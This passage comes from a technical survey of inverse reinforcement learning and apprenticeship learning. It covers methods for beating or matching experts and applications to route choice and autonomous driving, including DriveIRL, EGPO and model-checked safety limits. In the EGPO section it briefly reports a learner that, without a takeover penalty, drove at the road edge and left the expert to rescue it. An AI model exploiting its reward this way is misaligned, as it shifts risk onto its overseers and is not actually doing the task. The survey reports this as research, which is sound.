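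Swamy and colleagues also tested a compromise called FILTER, which starts some trials from the expert's states and others from the ordinary starting states. It found good policies faster than a standard IRL method on four of five simulated tasks. For walking robots, an even split worked better than always starting from the expert's states. In mazes, where finding the way is the hard part, always starting from the expert's states worked best.

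This approach suits simulators, because on a real road nobody can put a car back in the middle of a junction at 30 miles per hour with all the other cars where they were. The search methods that Swamy and colleagues build on are also only guaranteed to compete with policies that visit similar states to the expert's. Focusing on those states shortens the search, but it doesn't guarantee finding a much better policy that visits different ones.

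### Mixing in the expert's recordings

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) achieve a similar reduction in trial and error without special starting states. They prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over all the guessed rewards, so it never needs to find the best policy for any one of them.

Let a be the learner's average shortfall from the expert when each round is scored with that round's guessed reward. Let b be how much larger the average difference between the two would have been, per step, under the best single reward for exposing it than under the guesses. Then the learner's shortfall under the true reward is at most a + bH, where H is the number of steps. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and H = 100, the learner is at most 1.5 below the expert.

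They turn this into two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE uses a mixture of the learner's trials and the expert's recordings to estimate how good each action is, so the learner has examples of good states before it can reach them itself. HyPER also fits a model of the dynamics to this mixture. It practises inside the model, where it can start from any state, and uses the real environment only to run its current policy and collect more data. This is much like Abbeel and Ng's 2005 cycle of flying, failing and refitting, except that HyPER infers the reward. It therefore suits a learner that knows neither the reward nor the dynamics but can run trials. Its guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow, and the effect of these errors scales with H².

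On simulated walking robots, with 64 demonstrations per task, HyPE and HyPER both reached the expert's level faster than the alternatives. HyPE ran for a million steps and HyPER for 150,000. At ten decisions a second, HyPER's run would take about four hours.

A harder test had a four-legged robot cross a large maze. The standard methods that practised in the maze, including FILTER, all scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but below behaviour cloning, which didn't practise at all. HyPER did better than cloning. FILTER had done well in these mazes in 2023, but Ren and colleagues explain that its best results there had also relied on mixing in the expert's data, which the earlier paper didn't mention. In these mazes, the learner needed to know the expert's actions as well as where she went.

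### Exploring on purpose to beat the expert

FILTER, HyPE and HyPER save exploration by staying close to the expert. Two methods from 2025 accept more exploration in order to outperform her.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, call their method imitation learning with double exploration (ILDE). It adds up three rewards:

- An imitation reward is high when a classifier can't tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's.
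- A curiosity reward is high when a model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state badly, which suggests that the learner is doing something the expert didn't.
- An exploration bonus is high for states that differ from the others the learner has visited recently.

The learner had only the first tenth or so of a single life in each Atari game, between about 12 and 200 steps of play. It then trained for 50 million steps. These are the average scores:

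| Game | Expert | Imitation reward only | ILDE without imitation reward | ILDE | Steps before ILDE stayed above the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 11,453 | 11,453 | 5.7 million |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 60,931 | 64,498 | 4.1 million |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 43,708 | 59,109 | 4.9 million |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 54,169 | 70,566 | 4.1 million |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 27,495 | 23,716 | 41.8 million |
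| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 16,526 | 25,361 | 46.7 million |

ILDE beat the expert's average score in all six games and scored 5.33 times as much on average. The Star Gunner result is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs (38,557) was larger than the mean.

Most of the improvement didn't come from imitation. The learner averaged 4.71 times the expert's score without the imitation reward, and 0.37 times with the imitation reward alone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success depends partly on games that reward novelty. In many Atari games, a player who keeps seeing new things is alive and making progress. In driving, seeking novelty could lead the learner onto the wrong side of the road, since that is among the states least like a good driver's recordings. The expert was also an agent trained for only 10 million steps, a fifth of the learner's total, although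 it learned from the true score.

ILDE had a smaller advantage over a method that used curiosity alone on four simulated robot tasks, with 10 million steps each. ILDE averaged 1,878 on Hopper, compared with 1,447 for the other method, but only 998 compared with 997 on Walker2d. Zhao and colleagues don't give the expert's scores for these tasks, so the results don't show whether ILDE outperformed the expert. They also prove a bound on how much the learner loses while it trains, but for a different version of the algorithm than the one they tested.

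*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents DIIQN, which gives the learner the true reward and so is not IRL. The demonstrations only speed up the search. They contain states but no actions, so the learner guesses each action by finding the most similar transition in its own experience.

For each training example, DIIQN decides how much to learn from the expert's move instead of the learner's own. The weight on the expert is

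min(q · w, e).

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. q is high if the expert's action looks better than the learner's under current estimates, w rises as the learner trains more around that state, and e is high if the guess at the expert's action seems reliable. With q = 0.9, w = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the expert's action gets 45% of the weight. In Space Invaders, the average weight on the expert's action rose for the first 1.5 million steps, stayed high for another million, and then fell almost to zero as the learner overtook the expert.

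The tests ran for 5 million steps on each of five simplified Atari games. In four of them, DIIQN's returns were 24% to 130% higher than those of the same kind of learner without demonstrations. In Space Invaders, the expert scored 95, while the learner scored 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis deliberately stopped training their expert agents early, so more practice with the true reward would have been enough to beat them. The demonstrations made learning faster. The clearest measurement comes from a small maze in which the expert could make some moves that the learner couldn't. An extended version of the method looks for a sequence of the learner's own moves that rejoins the expert's path. It reached the best possible performance after 43,000 steps, 64% fewer than the 121,000 needed without demonstrations.

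### Learning without any trials

A learner that uses only recorded data does no exploring. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) presents the first IRL algorithm proven to use data efficiently in this setting. However, the learner still needs a policy, which it has no way to test.

The usual safeguard is pessimism, as in Syed and Schapire's model, but often in a milder form, where the learner penalizes anything the recordings cover poorly. Suppose a side road would save the driver 3 points, but no recording shows it, so the learner subtracts 5 for uncertainty and stays on the expert's route. The recordings contain no evidence of whether the side road is flooded or clear, so the learner may be avoiding a flood or missing a better route. With a smaller penalty, it would take more shortcuts, including more flooded ones.

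Ren and colleagues consider explicit pessimism "brittle in practice", and one attraction of their mixed approach is that it replaces the pessimism penalty with trials. The learner therefore discovers hazards, such as a flooded road, by encountering them.

### A proposal from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that a learner with near-optimal demonstrations might avoid exploration altogether by using IRL or apprenticeship learning. More modestly, they suggested that a small set of demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and the learner could then limit how far it explored from that policy.

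The first suggestion works if someone supplies the dynamics or if the learner stays close to what the recordings cover. Neither condition helps a learner much if it is meant to discover something better in an unfamiliar environment.

There is good evidence for the modest suggestion that demonstrations reduce trial and error. They cut the number of steps by about two thirds in the maze, and HyPER matched experts with far fewer steps than standard IRL. But tens of thousands of steps is still a lot of trial and error for a real car, and a step count doesn't measure how dangerous the steps were.

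Ren and colleagues note that penalising departures from a cloned policy often works well, but can make the learner average different ways of doing the same thing. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average path hits it. Staying near a baseline also limits how much the learner can improve. This matters little when the demonstrations are near-optimal, as the 2016 proposal assumes, but a learner with a poor expert may have to move far from the baseline to do much better.

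The counts in the table come from different tasks, and learning from a game's screen is harder than crossing a small maze, so they allow only a rough comparison of how much trial and error each method needs.

| Method | Supplied besides demonstrations | Where the trials took place | Number of trials | Did it beat the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | Nowhere | None | Sometimes, by removing random slips |
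| Feature matching (2004) | Dynamics and features | Simulator | 30 rounds of training for each driving style | No, it aims to match |
| Helicopter flights (2006–2010) | Most of the physics and part of the reward | Real helicopter | A few rounds of flights | Often, in the pilot's opinion |
| T-REX | Rankings | Simulator | 50 million frames per Atari game | Best demonstration in 7 of 8 Atari games |
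| D-REX | Recordings of doing nothing, for games only | Simulator | 50 million frames per game or 1 million steps per robot | Best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks |
| AceIRL | Expert's choices in the states it explores | Simulator | 10,780 samples with four paths | No, it assumes an optimal expert |
| FILTER | Ability to start from the expert's states | Simulator | 1 million steps in the 2024 robot tests | No, it aims to match |
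| HyPE | Nothing | Simulator | 1 million steps per robot | No, it aims to match |
| HyPER | Nothing | Simulator and a learned model | 150,000 steps per robot, plus practice in the model | No, it aims to match |
| ILDE | Rewards for novelty | Simulator | 50 million steps per game | Average score in 6 of 6 games |
| DIIQN | True reward | Simulator | 5 million steps per game | Yes, in Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders |

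## Driving and other tasks where mistakes are costly

Driving became the standard example of apprenticeship learning because it seems to suit the method well. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) points out that trial and error on the road can be dangerous, whereas human driving is easy to record in vast amounts. The trade-offs in driving are also hard to write down. Developers usually tune a self-driving car's scoring function by hand, and *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes this as painstaking work in which improving the car in one area often makes it worse in another. A car with the wrong trade-offs may be too timid for traffic or too aggressive, and *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*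 (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) notes that both are unsafe.

But driving is also a hard case. Good drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain almost no examples of what to avoid. Other road users react to what the car does, and many drivers share the same bad habits.

### Crashes that nobody demonstrates

If drivers crash once every 500,000 miles on average, a set of recordings that covers 100,000 miles has an 82% chance of containing no crash.

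Such recordings still contain some information about crashes. A driver who passes thousands of oncoming cars without steering into one evidently prefers not to, and a learner that knows the dynamics can work out that she could have. But the learner can't tell from the recordings how much worse a crash is than, say, arriving late. If she had a million chances to steer into oncoming traffic and never did, her rate of doing so is probably below 3 in a million. Under the noisy-expert model with α = 1, crashing must then be worse than staying in her lane by at least ln(1,000,000/3), or about 12.7. The recordings are consistent with a difference of 13 or of 13,000.

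The difference matters when the learner has to weigh a risk. If arriving a minute earlier is worth 1, a learner that settled on 13 would accept a 5% chance of a crash to save a minute, while one that settled on 13,000 would refuse any risk above 1 in 13,000. The number it settles on depends on its prior, or on any preference for small weights that the designers built in.

In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) encountered a mild version of this problem. They used the projection version of the 2004 algorithm on a simulated highway, with 90 demonstrations and features that recorded the distance to obstacles in 13 directions. Some distances never occurred, and their weights were zero.

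*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a more alarming example. The learner had to cross a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy was the best one under the true reward, but it still had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. An expert with that risk would never produce 10,000 safe runs in a row by chance, so the set must contain only her successes. The 2004 algorithm found the goal, but it gave the unsafe cells about the same reward as other poor cells nearby. The policy it learned had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, more than three times the expert's.

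When people demonstrate driving, they tend to avoid failures, because they want to show the task done properly and because failing on purpose could wreck the car.

### Other drivers and shared habits

The recordings show how traffic responded to the expert, but traffic may respond differently to a learner that brakes earlier or merges later. This also makes testing difficult. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested their system by replaying recorded traffic around a simulated car, and the replayed vehicles couldn't react to it. If the learner brakes earlier than the expert did, the recorded car behind may hit it when a real driver would have slowed down. The researchers therefore treat the safety score as a lower bound. But the score could also be too high, because a recorded driver who slowed down to let the expert merge will also slow down for the learner, even if the learner merges too abruptly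 for a real driver to avoid it.

Zhu and Zhao found in 2021 that research on interaction with other road users was still "highly preliminary".

Recording more drivers doesn't remove the habits they share, such as following too closely in fog. A learner can easily treat a habit as a goal. For a sensor on one side of the car, Sharifzadeh and colleagues' learner gave the highest weight to the shortest distance, because the expert liked to drive right next to the highway wall.

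### Matching the routes people choose

Choosing a route avoids most of these difficulties, and the largest studies of IRL on real data are about this task. The dynamics are known from the road map, since turning left reliably leads to the street on the left, and a poor route usually adds only a few minutes to the trip.

In the study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers described earlier, Ziebart and colleagues divided the road network into more than 300,000 segments and summarized each route with 22 totals, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, they inferred the reward from a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of these trips, compared with 43% for a prediction based on travel time alone.

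In a shorter account of the same work, Ziebart and colleagues say they used the model to recommend routes that include some of the tricks cab drivers use to avoid traffic. This is a sensible use of an expert's knowledge, though the published test measures only how closely the model's routes match the drivers' routes.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same idea to a road network with 200 million states. An inferred reward is more practical here than a policy copied from drivers, which would need different instructions for every destination. The system can compute the reward for each stretch of road once, store it, and then use an ordinary search to find the best path to any destination.

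The paper's new algorithm is a compromise between older ones. For the first H steps away from the recorded route, it models the driver as noisy. After that it assumes she takes the best route, an assumption that requires much less computation. With H = 1 this is the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy IRL. The choice of H made little difference to accuracy. In a test on a limited set of metropolitan areas, the new algorithm predicted 50.3% of car routes exactly and maximum entropy IRL 50.1%, with the same type of reward function.

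The paper's main result is that route accuracy improved by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers. These are relative gains in the share of trips where the predicted route exactly matched the traveller's. For cars worldwide, a hand-designed mix of travel time and penalties matched 42.8% of trips, and the share rose to 49.6%. The paper also calls this an improvement in "route quality", which is fair if travellers generally choose the routes that suit them. But as in the taxi study, a better route than the traveller's would count as a miss.

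Another reason to be careful with the result is that the recordings come from people who were using the app's active navigation. Many of them were presumably following a route that Google Maps had just suggested, so some of what the learner matched may have been the app's earlier suggestions.

### Matching how people steer

Parking is slightly closer to the dangerous part of driving. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrated trajectories to infer how to weight the terms of a path planner's cost function, and tested the method on a robotic car in a parking lot. According to Phan-Minh and colleagues, the method learned several driving styles from a handful of demonstrations, but in surroundings where nothing else moved. Learning a style again means matching the demonstrator. Silver,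 Bagnell and Stentz (2010) used expert examples in a similar way to set the planning costs of Crusher, a robot that drives over rough terrain.

Wu and colleagues learned rewards from recordings of real traffic at roundabouts. Maximum entropy IRL has to compare each recorded path with all the other paths the car could have taken. A real car has infinitely many, so they used a sample of plausible ones. Their program first finds paths around the obstacles, then smooths them so that a car could follow them, and finally tries different speeds along each. Their method learned a reward in about six minutes, while a method that searched for the best path in every round took up to 30 hours.

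They trained on 80 drives by cars that met no other traffic and on 150 encounters between a car joining the roundabout and one already in it. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and recorded paths. The new roads had a different layout from those in the training data.

| Method | Lone car, same roads | Lone car, new roads | Merging car, same roads | Merging car, new roads |
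|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Neural network without designed features | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

This is decent evidence that a reward built from a few sensible features can carry over to new roads. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neural network had too little data. Again, the results show only that the learner behaves like the expert.

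The inferred weights also show how the rarity of crashes affects the method. Hard braking and acceleration had a weight of 1, while the two features for closeness to the other car had weights of only 0.007 and 0.022. The program generated only collision-free paths for comparison, so the weights didn't have to account for why people avoid collisions. The low closeness weights therefore aren't evidence that drivers care little about hitting each other.

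### A car on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, used an inferred reward to drive a real car in dense city traffic. They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first to do so. It plans in three steps:

1. Generate 50 to 150 possible paths along the planned route, with accelerations from hard braking to a moderate increase in speed.
2. Discard the paths that fail a hand-written safety filter.
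3. Score the remaining paths with a neural network and follow the best one.

Only the third step uses IRL. The network learned from about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds. Phan-Minh and colleagues left out scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic at a suitable speed and distance.

Most scenes are uneventful, and in 29% of them the car is standing still, so the training gives extra weight to scenes that the network gets wrong. It multiplies the usual loss for each scene by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the network gives to the expert's path. A scene with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one with P = 0.1 keeps 81%. This helps with situations that are rare in the recordings, but not with those that are absent.

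The safety filter covers some of those. A path passes only if the car could follow the first part of it and still have a way to continue without a collision. This check depends on assumptions about what other road users will do, which the designers also wrote by hand. The filter leaves the network to learn things that are hard to specify, such as how much room to leave, but the network still needs the right features. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time-to-collision feature, the collision score in the replay tests rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

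Zhu and Zhao found that developers typically combine a learned driving policy with traditional methods that keep it safe. They add that balancing the best policy against hard limits is still difficult.

DriveIRL drove autonomously on the Las Vegas Strip and handled cars cutting in, vehicles ahead braking abruptly and hotel pickup zones. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can work in a real car if a safety filter screens the possible paths first. It doesn't show that the car drove more safely than the people it learned from, and the network was trained to choose the path most like theirs.

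No road test has shown that IRL made a car safer than its human experts. If human drivers crash once in 500,000 miles, the car would need to drive 1.5 million miles without crashing to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the inferred reward and how much from the filter.

### An expert who can take over

A learner driver practises on real roads with an instructor who can take the wheel. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, adapted this arrangement for training in a simulator. In their method, EGPO, the designers supply the reward, mainly for progress towards the destination, instead of inferring it. An expert who can take control makes the trial and error safer.

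At each step the learner proposes an action. If the expert would be very unlikely to choose that action, she acts instead, and the learner trains on what she did. The learner also receives a penalty for each takeover. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road and depended on the expert to take over, and it never completed a drive by itself.

They prove that the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted, is at most

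ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert does something unsafe, η is the threshold below which she rejects an action, and K is the size of the largest set of actions she would accept in any one state. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12,000ε, which is 120 times the limit for the expert driving alone. The bound is 0.012 if she makes one unsafe move in a million. If she makes one in 10,000, it is 1.2, which offers little assurance. The guarantee weakens as the expert becomes less safe, and in experiments with weaker experts the learner had more collisions during training.

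In the main experiment, the expert was itself a policy trained in the simulator. The table shows how the finished learners drove in new scenes without her help:

| Driver | Drives completed | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO completed about as many drives as the expert with fewer than half the collisions, although both collision figures had a wide spread. This is one of the few driving results in which a learner appears to be safer than its expert, but it comes from a simulator with a hand-written reward. The cloned policy had the fewest collisions, partly because it drove at an average of 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO.

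Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a person supervised the learner on a single simulated map. After 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving, the learner completed 90% of its drives. A method without an expert needed 185,000 steps to do as well. On a real road, the supervisor would have to notice every danger in time, as the helicopters' safety pilot had to, but a person can get tired or look away.

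### Requesting the missing demonstrations

If dangerous situations rarely occur in ordinary recordings, the learner can request demonstrations of them. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner chooses a starting situation and the expert demonstrates from there. For driving, the expert could do this in a simulator, where a child running into the road is as easy to set up as an empty street.

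The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, its return is at most ε below the best possible. Their method, PAC-EIG (the last three letters stand for expected information gain), works as follows:

1. Start with a prior probability for each possible reward, and update it from the demonstrations using the noisy-expert model.
2. Form a provisional policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be the best.
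3. For each state and each alternative action, estimate the probability that the alternative would be better by at least (1 − γ)ε. A loss smaller than this in every state adds up to less than ε overall.
4. Request a demonstration from the starting state that should reveal the most about these comparisons.
5. Repeat until the policy meets the target.

The learner requests only demonstrations that could change what it does. If it is already clear that braking is better than swerving in some situation, the learner doesn't need to find out by how much. An earlier method requested demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict, and Bajgar and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Their test grid had a "jail" cell that the learner could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert chose among them at random, and the earlier method kept requesting demonstrations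 from that cell forever.

They prove that the expected number of requests is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))²),

where h is the learner's initial uncertainty, which is at most ln 3 · |S||A|(|A| − 1). For 10 states, 2 actions, α = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7.8 million requests. As with the other bounds in this field, practice was much kinder. On a grid of 100 cells, a version of the method that concentrates on the states its policy visits most reached its target, with ε and δ both 0.1, within 50 requests. On a smaller grid where the learner could start anywhere, an older method without a guarantee did about as well.

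This guarantee is relative to the best policy, whereas feature matching guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the expert. If ε is smaller than the expert's suboptimality gap, a learner that meets the target has probably outperformed her. The driver in the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, had a gap of 1, so a target of ε = 0.5 would be enough.

However, the method makes strong assumptions. The learner must know the dynamics completely, there must be finitely many states and actions, and the expert's mistakes must follow the noisy-expert model with a known α. "Probably" also means probable according to the learner's beliefs, which can be wrong. The driver in fog doesn't fit the model, and requesting more demonstrations in fog could make the learner more confident that her mistake is correct. Bajgar and colleagues have tested the method only on grids, with simulated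 experts who follow the model.

### Checking the policy against a limit

Zhou and Li's answer to the missing failures is to state the safety requirement separately. The designers mark the unsafe states and set a limit, for example that the learner may have at most a 20% chance of entering one within 64 steps. A program called a model checker can then calculate this chance for any policy, given a model of the dynamics. Their algorithm combines the checker with feature matching:

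1. Start with a policy that meets the limit, however useless it is. Standing still often works.
2. Use feature matching to propose a policy that is closer to the expert's.
3. Let the model checker calculate its risk. If the policy meets the limit, keep it as a candidate.
4. If it doesn't, collect a set of paths by which it reaches danger, with a total probability above the limit. This is the counterexample.
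5. Choose new reward weights that favour the expert over the candidates and the candidates over the counterexamples. Give the counterexamples more emphasis after each failure. Compute the best policy for these weights and go back to step 3.

The algorithm stops when a safe policy's feature totals are close enough to the expert's. If further adjustment no longer helps, it stops and returns the closest safe policy it has found. The model checker in effect produces the failures that the expert never demonstrated. On the grid, the learner had an 82.6% risk without the checker. Limiting the risk to 20% gave a policy with a 19.0% risk, and limiting it to 5% gave one with a 4.2% risk. Both policies were safer than the expert's, which had a 24.6% risk, because the designers had told the learner which cells were unsafe.

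A second test was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the cart was too far to one side of the centre and the pole leaned too far to the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were perfect.

| Method | Risk of an unsafe state | Average steps before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
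| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. A moderate limit removed most of the risk and reduced performance by less than a third, but the strictest limit cut performance in half. In a third test, a car had to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill without breaking speed limits near the top. With a risk limit of 20%, it never reached the top in time.

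Zhou and Li prove that the final policy meets the limit and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy was. This guarantee may be weak if the starting policy is to stand still. The proof doesn't require the expert to be safe, which is an advantage over methods that learn about safety only from her. But the guarantee applies to the model of the dynamics, which Zhou and Li built from sampled data for the pole and the car. The proof doesn't cover the difference between that model and the real system.

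For driving, the model would have to include the other drivers and how they react, and it would be very large. The largest grid for which Zhou and Li report running times had 4,096 cells, and each round of learning and checking took about a minute. Even Sharifzadeh and colleagues' simplified highway, with three lanes and at most two other cars ahead, had 2⁵² possible states, or about 4.5 quadrillion.
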